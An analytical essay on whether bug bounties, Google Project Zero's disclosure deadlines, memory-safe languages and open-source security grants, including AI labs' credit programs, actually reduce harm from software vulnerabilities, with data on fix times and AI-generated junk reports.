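The main theoretical argument treats discovery as a race. In Kannan and Telang (2005), *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?*, an honest finder and an attacker look for the same flaw during a product's life. Let a be the chance that the finder discovers it in that time and b the chance that the attacker does, with each equally likely to succeed at any moment. The chance that the attacker gets there first is

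b × (1 − a/2)

If the finder and the attacker each have a 40% chance of finding the bug, the attacker wins 32% of the time. If a reward makes the finder search harder and raises the finder's chance to 80%, the attacker wins only 24% of the time with the same effort. In the model, a higher reward also reduces the attacker's effort, because a lower chance of winning gives the attacker less reason to search. The reward would shift the balance toward defense, because attackers would get less from the same effort.

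Kannan and Telang were nevertheless skeptical of the market for software flaws. In the early 2000s, firms such as iDefense bought flaws from finders and passed the information to paying subscribers. Such a firm benefits when non-subscribers are in danger, because more of them will then pay for protection. In their model, the firm profits most by leaking each flaw once its subscribers are safe. Users as a whole are then almost always worse off than under an unpaid system like CERT/CC's, which warns everyone.

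Banning leaks helps, but the firm still doesn't inform users who won't pay its price. If volunteers already report enough flaws, users can be better off without the firm. The best arrangement in the model is a publicly funded body that pays people who find flaws and then informs everyone.

Today's bounties mostly avoid this problem because the company that buys the report also makes the software. It can patch the flaw for all its users, and it has no reason to frighten some of them into buying a subscription. The race still applies to these bounties, however.

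*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) applies the idea to bounties run by software makers. The maker sets its rewards, then hunters and attackers decide how hard to search. When the reward for severe flaws is higher, hunters find flaws before attackers more often.

Fixing the flaws found through bug bounties reduces harm only if bounty hunters and attackers are looking for the same flaws. Ablon and Bogart's data are a reason to doubt this for one group of exploit developers, and the browser data are mixed.

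The benefit of bounties may also depend on how mature the software is. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* summarizes a model of the zero-day market that the company developed with researchers from MIT and Harvard. In that model, bounties help most with less mature software, and paying for better discovery tools is a more efficient way to reduce attackers' stock of zero-days. The second result runs counter to HackerOne's commercial interest, since the company earns money from bounties. But both results come from a simulation, not from observed attacks.

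### AI-written reports

AI has made bug reports much easier to write, but maintainers still have to check them. The effect on curl, an open-source data transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations, is unusually well documented. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has described it in a series of blog posts, including *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024), *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) and *The pressure*.

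From 2019 to October 2024, curl's bounty brought in 477 reports, and the project confirmed 73 of them, about 15%. In 2025 the confirmed share fell below 5%, which meant the team was checking more than 20 reports for each real flaw, up from six or seven. Many of the unconfirmed reports were what Stenberg calls AI slop: plausible descriptions of flaws that didn't exist, some of which took a long time to disprove.

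Stenberg ended curl's bounty on January 31, 2026, to remove the incentive to report invented flaws. The bounty had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws in almost seven years, and Stenberg had considered it a success until the junk reports arrived. curl was not typical. Reports to comparable open-source bounties, such as those for Ruby and Rails, had stayed flat or declined slightly while curl's rose sharply, according to HackerOne figures.

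Bugcrowd, another large bounty platform, said that its submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026 and that most were false or of low quality (Computing, *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*). In April the software company Nextcloud paused its bounty for the same reason.

curl started accepting reports through HackerOne again on March 1, still without rewards, and the slop largely stopped. Almost every report now involved AI, but the quality was higher than ever. The problem was now volume, with reports arriving more than once a day, about twice as often as in 2025. Stenberg expected curl to publish its thirtieth CVE of the year before the end of June, compared with 87 confirmed flaws in all the years of the bounty. None of the flaws from the past few years was rated above medium severity.

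Nobody can say how much of this was due to dropping the rewards, because AI tools were improving at the same time and curl had also changed reporting platforms twice. But curl clearly did not need to pay to receive plenty of real reports. It lacked people to deal with them. For each report, Stenberg has to check the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code and write an advisory. Funding maintainers would have shortened the queue of reports, which more spending on rewards would have lengthened.

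The Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded program that had paid curl's rewards, paused payouts in spring 2026 for a similar reason. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne said the balance between discovering flaws in open source and the capacity to fix them had "substantively shifted". The Node.js project, which makes widely used software for running web applications, then stopped paying for reports too. Its volunteers explained in *discontinuing security bug bounties* that they have no budget of their own for rewards but still accept reports.

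Platforms have responded to the flood of reports by making them harder to submit. Immunefi limits newcomers to one report a day until they earn their first reward, and Cantina takes a deposit that it keeps if the report is spam. For its own bounty program, GitHub now requires a working demonstration of each reported flaw. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) examines whether such rules help the companies they are supposed to protect.

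They extend the race model of Gal-Or and colleagues by adding the cost of checking reports and the effort hunters spend following the program's rules. Attackers don't submit reports, so the rules don't add to their work. In their model, the extra effort drives some hunters away, and attackers find more bugs first. The company loses more to break-ins but has fewer reports to check.

In the main example, stricter rules reduce the number of expert hunters from about 26 to 9. If checking reports is free, the rules raise the company's total costs from 13.1 to 14.3 in the model's units. If checking is expensive enough, the company saves more on checking than it loses from the extra damage. That break-even point is higher for companies that would lose more in a break-in, so the rules are more likely to hurt them.

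The platform might not notice the harm, because statistics on individual hunters improve even as the total search effort falls. With fewer rivals, each remaining hunter's chance of being first to a severe flaw rises from 1.7% to 2.3%. Raising the bounty doesn't fully solve the problem. In one version of the model, a company that raises its bounty to the best new level keeps 42% of its hunters and is still worse off than before.

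The model leaves out junk reports, which the rules are meant to stop, so it probably makes the rules look worse than they are. The example also assumes that attackers win most races. When Oyama and colleagues reduced the attackers' share to more plausible levels, the break-even point fell, and rules that had hurt the company could help it. They suggest filtering out bad reports directly, as long as the filter rarely rejects good ones.

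They also calculate that a company would need about 13 reports in its own records to detect the drop in reports, and at least 112 break-ins to detect the rise in damage.

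## Do companies' own vulnerability research teams reduce harm?

A bounty pays for whatever outsiders choose to report, while a company that employs researchers full-time can also let them work on a hard target for months and press the software's maker until it releases a fix. Google's Project Zero is the best-documented team of this kind. Schoen, who works there, says its purpose is to make flaws harder for attackers to find and exploit. However, most of the figures the team publishes measure how quickly other companies fix the flaws it reports, not how much harder attackers' work has become.

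### How the 90-day deadline works

For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let each vendor decide when to publish a flaw. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed, according to the team's disclosure FAQ (Google Project Zero, 2019).

Makers now get 90 days to fix a flaw. If a maker releases a fix in that time, the team publishes the technical details 30 days later, which gives users time to install the fix. Otherwise the team publishes them on day 90. A maker can get an extension if it commits to releasing a fix within another 14 days. Makers get only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Google had made only ten exceptions in 2,103 cases, including one for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which stayed private for 216 days.

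The extension dates from February 2015. Of the 1,927 flaws in the team's records from then until July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. The team published the other 60 without a patch.

A fix from the maker often doesn't reach users directly. If the flaw is in a graphics chip's driver, the chip company writes the patch, but each phone company then has to add it to its own updates. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, calls the delay between these steps the "upstream patch gap". To shorten it, the team started a trial on July 29, 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which maker received the report, which product has the flaw and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. A phone company that sees the announcement can start asking its supplier for the patch.

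In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the added pressure on makers but worried that announcements that don't indicate severity could cause unnecessary panic. He also pointed out that Google isn't neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. From 2019 to 2021, 26% of Project Zero's reports went to Microsoft, 23% to Apple and 16% to Google.

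### Have software makers become faster?

Project Zero reported 376 flaws under its standard deadline in those three years. When Schoen published the figures, makers had fixed 351 (93.4%) and declined to fix 14, and 11 were still open. According to the summary of Schoen's post, makers took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier.

The 80-day figure is not among the post's yearly averages, which start at 67 days in 2019. It is presumably the average for 2018, three years before 2021. Measured from 2019, the average fix time fell by 15 days instead of 28, and 13 days of that drop happened in the first year.

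Even the 15 days may overstate the change. If each maker's share of the reports is held at its 2019 level, about two-thirds of the improvement comes from a mixed group of smaller makers and projects, whose average fell from 63 days to 29. Schoen acknowledges that this could reflect a change in what the team chose to examine. For Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux together, the average fell only from 68 days to 62, and Google's rose from 49 to 53.

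Google Project Zero's 2025 trial has produced newer data, because the team now lists the dates of every report in *Reporting Transparency 2025* and, for 2026, in *Reporting Transparency*. The last two rows of this table are averages of the listed times.

| When Google reported the flaws | Flaws | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 199 | 67 |
| 2020 | 87 | 54 |
| 2021 | 63 | 52 |
| June to December 2025 | 37 | 81 |
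| January to early August 2026 | 46 (6 unfixed) | At least 68 |

The 2025 average includes three flaws in BigWave, apparently one of Google's own components, that took about 200 days each. Without them, the average would be 70 days.

By November 3, makers had fixed 57 of the 2026 flaws, in an average of 48 days. That average exaggerates any improvement because quick fixes enter it first, and another 44 reports were still open and within their deadline. The table therefore includes only reports old enough to have either a fix or a missed deadline. It counts the six overdue flaws at their age on November 3, so the true average will be higher. Five of those six are in Google's own Pixel phones or Android, and two of them were 231 days old.

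The team has recently concentrated on chips, drivers and code that decodes images, so these averages aren't directly comparable with the older ones. Even so, the 52-day figure is out of date, and the improvement may not have continued.

Fix times also don't show when users were protected, because they end before the fix reaches users' devices. For 46 of the 57 flaws fixed in 2026, the team doesn't know when the first user's device was protected. In one 2025 case where it knew the date, Samsung had a fix on October 7 and the first phone got it on October 28.

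In open-source software, attackers can use that interval to study the patch. Between 2019 and 2021, fixes for WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser, were public for an average of 61 days before Apple released them to users. The average was 25 days for Chrome and 21 for Firefox.

### Did the deadline make a difference?

Google says one unnamed maker responded 40% faster to reports about the same product over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy. Fix times from 2025 also suggest makers plan around the deadline. Microsoft took between 75 and 103 days to fix each of the 12 Windows flaws that Project Zero reported in the second half of that year.

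But there is no control group, so nobody knows how quickly the same makers would have fixed similar flaws without a deadline. The team's researchers also choose their own targets. Deadlines were becoming standard across the industry, so makers may have sped up anyway. Even if Google's deadline made them fix the flaws it reported sooner, they may have taken longer to fix flaws reported by others. Google believes some makers prioritize its reports over those without a deadline.

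Some older evidence comes from outside Google. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that vendors were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once a flaw was public.

In the raw data, from 2001 to 2003, however, public flaws stayed unpatched longer than privately reported ones, according to a plot in The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post that reanalyzes the data. The post suggests that people report the most dangerous flaws privately and makers fix those first. After adjusting for severity, it concludes that private reports took about 35% longer to fix. This conclusion seems backwards, because a positive coefficient in this kind of model means faster patching, and the net coefficient for private reports is positive.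 The model also fits the data poorly, so it's weak evidence either way.

Arora and colleagues' result is some evidence that publication speeds up patches. It is weaker evidence about the effect of threatening to publish, which is how Google's deadline works in most cases.

If the deadline caused the whole 15-day improvement between 2019 and 2021, removing 15 days of exposure from each of Project Zero's 351 fixed flaws could have kept attackers from discovering roughly one to 12 of them in time. The low estimate assumes that attackers found these flaws at the rate in the RAND data, where outsiders found 5.76% of one group's secret flaws in a median year. The high estimate uses the rate that Herr and colleagues measured for Android, about 20% in three months. Neither study measured how often attackers find defenders' flaws, so this is only a rough range.

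Finding the flaws probably reduces harm more than speeding up the fixes. Without Project Zero, many of the 351 flaws might have gone unfixed for years. Even at the lower rate, attackers would have found about 20 of them in the first year.

### Does publishing without a patch put users at risk?

The obvious objection to the disclosure deadline is that attackers sometimes learn about a flaw before users can fix it. By July 2025, Project Zero had disclosed 95 of 2,131 flaws this way.

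Google replies that these publications make little difference to attackers in the short term. A modern attack usually needs a sequence of several flaws, and a typical Project Zero report describes only one. Turning that flaw into a working attack takes skill and time, and a patch usually arrives soon after the deadline. Google argues that anyone able to do this before the patch could have found their own flaw or used one of many equally useful ones.

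This is a reasonable defense of the deadline, but it weakens the case for fixing flaws one at a time. If Google argues that attackers' ability to switch to other flaws limits the harm of publishing one, it must also accept that this ability limits the benefit of patching one.

Google also says that attackers reuse flaws published at the deadline about as often as those published after a patch, though the FAQ gives no figures. Outside research on published exploit code in general is less reassuring. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, one study found that attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them in about nine of the 15 months it covered. The researchers concluded that releasing exploit code can favor either side, depending on the timing.

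The team's better argument is that publishing leads to structural changes. Its researchers use what they learn to propose protections that work against many flaws at once, like OpenBSD's, and often suggest them to the makers.

### The exposed counterterrorism operation

In 2020, Project Zero and Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks state-backed hackers, found websites that infected visitors' phones and computers. Blechová's *Google shutting down an active counterterrorism operation (2020)* dates the first discovery to February and a second wave to October. The hackers used at least 11 zero-days in under a year. Google got the flaws fixed, depriving a capable attacker of them, and published its analysis in early 2021.

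In March 2021, MIT Technology Review reported that the hackers were conducting a counterterrorism operation for a Western government. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, some people inside Google argued that such operations should not be made public, and it was unclear whether Google had warned any government. The government's identity and the targets remain unknown.

Michael Coppola, a security researcher, later accused Google of unilaterally destroying an ally's capabilities. Pixel Envy's *When Google Burned a U.S.-Allied Counterterrorism Operation* accepts that the consequences could have been catastrophic, but argues that unreported flaws eventually reach people who should never have them. Google also justified its decision by saying that others would eventually use the same flaws, as corbet (2021) quotes from the magazine in *Google’s top security teams unilaterally shut down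 a counterterrorism operation*. Muffett, in *Google*, argues more bluntly that ordinary software doesn't exist to serve government operations and that anyone who finds a bug should fix it.

Verdict gives the standard example of EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency developed in secret and that criminals used in the 2017 WannaCry malware, which disrupted parts of Britain's health service. But WannaCry followed a leak of the agency's tools, so it doesn't show that other attackers would have discovered the flaw themselves. On the RAND figures, a secret exploit lasts almost seven years on average. Google's justification is therefore stronger for agencies that can't keep their tools secret.

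Losing several flaws did not stop this well-funded attacker for long. Eight months after Google first discovered the operation, the same group was using seven new zero-days, which it may have had in reserve or bought. Replacing the first set probably cost a good deal. Project Zero's work made the operation more expensive, but there is no public estimate of how much more.

### Big Sleep and the attack that Google says it stopped

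Project Zero has since worked with Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, to build Big Sleep, an AI agent that searches for vulnerabilities. Its first publicly announced find was a flaw in SQLite, a small database program that many other products include. Google Project Zero (2024) reports that neither SQLite's own tests nor Google's fuzzing service had caught it. The team hopes that finding such flaws before software is released will give defenders an "asymmetric advantage", because attackers would have no chance to use them.

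In 2025 Google made a larger claim about another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965. In *A summer of security*, Google calls the flaw critical and says it was "known only to threat actors" who were about to use it. Google says it fixed the flaw in time by combining Big Sleep with threat intelligence (information about what attackers are doing).

If that is right, it is an unusually direct case of a prevented attack, because the attackers had already found the flaw and one doesn't have to guess whether they ever would have. But the public evidence is thin. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google's intelligence team had first seen traces of the planned attack, but Google did not name the attackers. It also refused to explain how it had stopped them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*.

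The official entry, MITRE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), describes a smaller role for the AI, crediting Vlad Stolyarov, a human analyst at Google, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". The flaw's severity score is 7.2 out of 10, which is high but not critical, and an attacker would need a way to feed their own database commands to the program. In an April 2026 assessment, CISA recorded demonstration code for the flaw but no active exploitation. The lack of exploitation doesn't show whether Google stopped an attack in time or no attack was coming.

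The analysts' information was probably essential. Google knew from it that a flaw existed and roughly where to look, so Big Sleep could search for one that was certain to matter. Without such information, an AI agent could find far more flaws but prevent few attacks. The fix was also subject to the upstream patch gap, because products that include SQLite's code had to adopt it too. MITRE's entry lists older versions of Siemens industrial products that contain the vulnerable code.

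### Removing a whole class of flaw

Google has also funded in-house work to prevent flaws from being written. Many serious flaws are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Programmers have to avoid these errors themselves in the languages C and C++, while Java, Kotlin and Rust prevent most of them automatically.

Around 2019, the Android team began favoring memory-safe languages for new code, while leaving most of the old code in place. Google (2022), Google (2024) and Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) report what followed.

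| Year | Memory-safety flaws in Android | Share of all Android flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2023 | Slightly more than in 2022 | Lower than in 2022 |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | No count given | Below 20% (year incomplete) |

This worked without rewriting the old code because people gradually find and fix old flaws, so most of the remaining ones are in recent code. If flaws disappear at a constant rate and last L years on average, new code has e^(t/L) times as many flaws per line as code that is t years old. Google's simulation used an L of 2.5 years, which means new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. A study of open-source projects implies a ratio of 3.4. So when developers stop adding memory-safety flaws, the total starts to fall quickly.

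In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more searching for flaws eventually favors defenders only because no new flaws appear. Safer programming languages bring real software closer to that condition, which also makes it harder for attackers to replace each flaw that a team like Project Zero finds.

Google is cautious about crediting the languages with the whole decline. Over the same period, it tested its old C and C++ code more heavily and added protections such as Scudo, a memory manager that makes some errors harmless. It argues that these measures can't explain most of the change, because other projects adopted similar tools without a similar decline. The comparison is useful but informal. The table counts reported flaws, so its figures depend on how hard people searched. Google attributes the small rise in 2023 to an unusually large number of reports.

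Developers have found far fewer memory-safety flaws per line in Android's Rust code than in its older C and C++ code, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. By late 2025, Android had about 5 million lines of Rust, in which developers had found one potential memory-safety flaw, fixed before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in the older code. A rate based on one flaw is uncertain, but even the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is only about 1.1 per million. However, people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code, so the comparison may overstate Rust's advantage.

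Using Rust instead of C++ may even save money. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and that developers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. A defense that makes development cheaper can shift the balance without a larger defense budget, but this comparison leaves out the cost of training developers and connecting Rust code to C++ code.

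The total number of flaws in Android stayed fairly steady from 2019 to 2022, at around 20 a month. The counts and shares in the table imply that flaws other than memory-safety errors roughly doubled, from about 70 a year to about 150. Google says these other flaws are mostly less dangerous. In 2022, memory-safety errors made up 36% of Android's flaws but 86% of the critical ones, and over the preceding few years they accounted for 78% of those known to have been exploited in the wild. They are especially useful to attackers because a single error can give control of everything a program has access to, while a mistake in a permission check usually exposes only one thing.

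Attackers can still switch to the other kinds of flaws, but they will often need more of them to do the same damage. Google has not published counts of attacks on Android users before and after the change, so how much the change has reduced break-ins is unknown.

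## Do security grants and free tools for open source reduce harm?

Google could change how Android's developers write code because it runs the project. No company has that kind of control over most of the open-source libraries that other software depends on. Companies that want to make these libraries safer can give the maintainers money, tools or staff, but they gave very little until something went badly wrong.

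### Why companies underpay for shared code

Suppose 1,000 companies use a library, and a $100,000 security review would save each of them $1,000 in expected losses. The review would save $1 million in total, ten times its cost, but a company that pays for it alone loses $99,000. Every company does better if another one pays. Matteo Collina, who sits on Node.js's technical steering committee, describes the result in the *2024 Annual Report* (2025) of Alpha-Omega, a grant fund that Google, Microsoft and Amazon pay for. He writes that companies that rely on Node.js overwhelm its maintainers with demands but contribute little.

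The Heartbleed bug, disclosed in April 2014, drew wide attention to how little funding critical open source software received. The bug had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years and let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and encryption keys. OpenSSL protected a large share of the world's websites, but it received only about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer.

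Later that month the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative. About a dozen technology companies pledged at least $100,000 a year each for three years, and some of the money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. A pool like this can work if each member is large enough to save more than it contributes.

OpenSSL improved a great deal. In *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020), James Walden found that by the end of 2016 the number of code changes per month had tripled, the code had become much less complex, and developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. Walden warns against judging a project by its number of known flaws, because a low number may only mean that nobody is looking. The improvement can't all be attributed to the Initiative, since Heartbleed also brought OpenSSL attention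 and other help. The study also did not measure attacks.

### Free testing: OSS-Fuzz

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 with the Initiative's support. The service continuously runs fuzzers on open-source projects at Google's expense and privately sends maintainers the input that caused each crash. By May 2025, Google credited it with helping to find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects.

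*An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 bugs that OSS-Fuzz found in 316 projects. Developers often patched them quickly, which makes sense because a maintainer who can reproduce a crash doesn't have to argue about whether it is real. But developers rarely requested CVEs for the vulnerabilities, so many of them are missing from the public catalog.

Attackers would probably have found a larger share of the flaws that fuzzers find than of those that expert audits find, because similar fuzzers tend to hit the same flaws. This is an inference from how fuzzers work, not a count of prevented attacks.

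The service also takes work from maintainers. Somebody has to write the small programs that feed test data into each part of the code, and the fuzzer never reaches the parts that lack one.

### Alpha-Omega's grants

Alpha-Omega began in February 2022 with $5 million from Google and Microsoft. It belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the Linux Foundation group that succeeded the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Its Alpha strategy concentrates help on the most important projects, while its Omega strategy uses automated scanning on thousands of others.

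In 2024, a contractor scanned over 9,000 software packages and reported only 75 bugs, 30 of them severe. Alpha-Omega concluded that open-source projects are "remarkably secure" and that most problems come from outdated dependencies. It had also hoped to spread good security practices across these projects, but acknowledges that it "did not get this done" because maintainers of smaller projects were reluctant to take on more work.

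More recent scans suggest that the first conclusion was premature. A tracker from the security company Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 open-source codebases, or 29 per codebase. Alpha-Omega's contractor had found one for every 120 packages. The Trail of Bits projects are probably larger, its searches went deeper, and its total includes closed reports. But the gap is so wide that the 2024 result probably reflects the limits of the scanning tools more than the quality of the code.

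Most of Alpha-Omega's money goes to people. In 2024 it made 20 grants worth $4.55 million:

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff | $2,860,000 | 63% |
| Package registries | $662,400 | 15% |
| Audits and repairs | $626,500 | 14% |
| Experiments | $400,000 | 9% |

Node.js had no security working group in 2021. According to Collina, engineers paid by Alpha-Omega have since helped the project double its security releases. The Rust Foundation used its grant to hire two full-time engineers. Before that, three part-time volunteers could only react to problems. This evidence comes mostly from the recipients and describes work done rather than harm prevented, but the funding does address a real shortage of people to do security work.

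The registry grants have the advantage that one fix to a registry reaches all its users at once, because a registry is a website from which developers download packages. Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025) describes a flaw in how Open VSX, a registry of extensions for code editors, published new versions. Somebody reported it on May 4, and the Eclipse Foundation, which runs the registry and receives Alpha-Omega money, deployed a fix on June 24. The foundation found no sign of a break-in but deactivated 81 extensions as a precaution. The fix took 51 days, about as long as Project Zero's average in 2021, but users did not have to install an update afterward.

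Some grants also pay for protection against whole classes of flaws. Alpha-Omega has helped fund Rust support in the Linux kernel and compiler checks that exposed major unnoticed bugs there.

Alpha-Omega's *Scaling Open Source Security with AI* reports over $7 million in payments for 2025, including $1.25 million for more than 60 audits. OpenSSF (2026), published the same day, puts the year's investment at $5.8 million in 14 projects, a figure that may cover fewer grants. It also reports that security engagements led to 52 fixed vulnerabilities. If these all came from the $1.25 million of audits, each fix cost about $24,000. If attackers would have found 5% of the flaws, each flaw kept from them cost about $480,000, more than the $340,000 estimated for Google's higher bounties. But audits also produce tests and advice that may prevent later flaws, and these projects don't have a company like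 Google to pay for their bounties.

### What the AI labs give

In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, GitHub and Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS said its share was $2.5 million. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage the money. Alpha-Omega wants to help at least 10,000 critical projects use advanced AI security tools before attackers have wide access to them. If the whole sum went to that goal, each project would get at most $1,250 on average.

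OpenAI's $1 million grant program began in 2023. OpenAI's *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (June 2024) reported over 600 applications and described eight projects, but gave no grant amounts or measured results. At least three of the eight were about protecting AI systems themselves, for example against hidden instructions that hijack a chatbot. That research is useful, but it does little to protect an open source library like OpenSSL.

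OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) reports that the company had funded 28 projects from more than 1,000 applications by March 2025. If it had spent the entire fund, the average grant would have been about $36,000. OpenAI reported "critical insights" from these projects but gave no figures for flaws fixed or attacks stopped. It also introduced small grants, paid in credits, for quick experiments.

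In the next expansion, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) committed $10 million, all in credits, to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. One recipient, Socket, uses OpenAI's models to detect malicious packages in registries. An announcement on the grants directory Granted AI names Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits as other recipients. All four are security firms, not volunteer projects, although their work may help such projects.

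In August 2026, Anthropic followed its $4 million in donations with the Defender Advantage Fund (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The fund offers $35 million in credits to organizations that patch live flaws, automate scanning and patching, or make projects resistant to whole classes of attack. It started with a few large pilot grants, and Anthropic said it would name the first recipients within weeks.

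| Commitment | Cash | Credits at list price | Published about recipients or results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Unspecified part of $1M | The rest | 28 projects funded, eight described in 2024 |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | None announced | $10M | Eligibility rules; four recipients known |
| Seven companies, March 2026 | $12.5M in grants | None announced | Staff placed and advisories handled |
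| Anthropic, April 2026 | $4M | Up to $100M | Flaws found with the model |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | None announced | $35M | Purposes of the grants |

### What are the credits worth?

A dollar of credits usually costs the lab less than a dollar. If running the model costs half the list price and recipients use 60% of their credits, a $35 million commitment in credits costs the lab $10.5 million. The lab also sets the list price, so it can make the same gift look twice as large by doubling that price.

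The credits' value to recipients doesn't depend on what the lab paid to provide them. If recipients would have spent only $7 million of their own money on the model, the credits are worth about $7 million to them. The credits could be worth more than their list price if they come with access to a model that recipients can't otherwise buy.

Cash is more flexible than credits because it can buy credits or pay a maintainer's rent. If Anthropic's $35 million in credits had been cash, it would have funded about 154 grants at Alpha-Omega's 2024 average of $227,445. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) notes that "Credits are not maintainers", since they help projects that already have people to run the model.

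GitHub's package is more balanced, but small. Each project in its program gets $10,000 in cash, plus training and credits for Microsoft's cloud service, according to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*. GitHub holds back $4,000 of the cash, paying $2,000 at a security check-in after six months and $2,000 after a year. This gives projects a reason to keep working on security after the training ends.

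### Finding flaws or fixing them?

Money for finding flaws is useful only if maintainers can keep up with what people already report. Suppose a project receives 20 reports of real flaws a month and its maintainers have time to fix 10. If a grant doubled the number of reports, they would still fix only 10, but if it paid for 50% more maintainer time, they could fix 15.

After its 2024 grants, Alpha-Omega wrote that open source lacks dedicated time for security even more than it lacks funding. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, warned in the Linux Foundation's announcement that grant money alone would not solve the problem that AI tools are causing for security teams. Daniel Stenberg had a similar experience at curl.

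AI has meanwhile made vulnerabilities much easier to find. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the best language models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. In six months of scanning, the company's models found over 29,000 candidate flaws, but people had reviewed only about 6,000.

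Hiring more reviewers might cost less than the $35 million in credits. At two hours each, checking the remaining 23,000 candidates would take one person about 23 years, which would cost under $6 million at an assumed $250,000 a year. If each takes a full day, the cost rises to about $23 million. But there may not be enough skilled reviewers to hire, and maintainers would still have to fix the confirmed flaws.

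Maintainers had merged fixes for 466 (23%) of the 2,036 reports in the Trail of Bits tracker. Another 213 reports had a fix waiting for approval, and the other 1,357 were at an earlier stage. Maintainers had thus merged fixes for 69% of the 679 reports that had one. This suggests that supplying patches helps, though people may have written patches for the easiest or most urgent flaws first.

Some merged fixes prevent little harm. Scores of the flaws on the list are in Scapy, a tool for capturing and creating network traffic. Many of these only let a malformed message interrupt a capture, so a ransomware gang is unlikely to pay for them.

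Credits can ease the shortage of time if recipients use them to check reports and write patches. If an AI tool halves the work per flaw, the maintainers in the example can fix all 20. Two of the three purposes of Anthropic's new fund include patching, so it could do more good than a fund that only supports discovery.

Anthropic has also started giving maintainers its findings without reviewing them first. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic rolls out program for 'long-term commitment' to secure critical infrastructure* that some projects had asked for everything its model found. Anthropic's new OSS Scanner service sends them free reports with a demonstration of each flaw and suggested patches, but some reports may be wrong. Anthropic was apparently the source of the delay for these projects, but they are unusual. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as built for projects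 that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and acknowledges that many others are overwhelmed. The service would add to the workload of those overwhelmed projects, which need help most.

*Human Connections in a Sea of Automation* (Swillus, 2026) reports that Alpha-Omega employs 30 security engineers to work inside Rust, PHP, FreeBSD and other projects, where they help maintainers check AI-generated reports and fix the flaws they identify. According to Alpha-Omega, Drupal, which makes software for running websites, handled 256 AI-assisted security advisories in five months with a grant for this kind of work. That is about 50 a month, which is a lot for a volunteer-based project, but nobody knows how many it would have handled without the money.

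The help may not last. The Rust Foundation's *An AI Security Engineer in Residence for the Rust Ecosystem* describes a job that runs for six months at first, with any extension depending partly on funding. Alpha-Omega wants projects to find other sponsors but calls the path to self-funded security staff "a long one". If the funding ends, projects will still receive large numbers of AI-generated reports.

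Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in October that although its partners had found many vulnerabilities, "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### What a government funder publishes

Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency uses public money to pay for maintenance and security work on open-source software. It lists each project it supports, along with the amount and the work funded. FreeBSD, for example, received €686,400 and the desktop software GNOME €1 million. OpenAI's descriptions of its eight featured projects give no amounts, so an outsider can't compare what each cost with what it achieved.

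Alpha-Omega falls in between. Its 2024 report gives FreeBSD's grant as $137,500 but mostly breaks spending down by category. However, its recipients publish monthly updates that include disappointments. Ruby Central, which runs the main registry for the Ruby language, admitted that few people were taking part in its new security working group.

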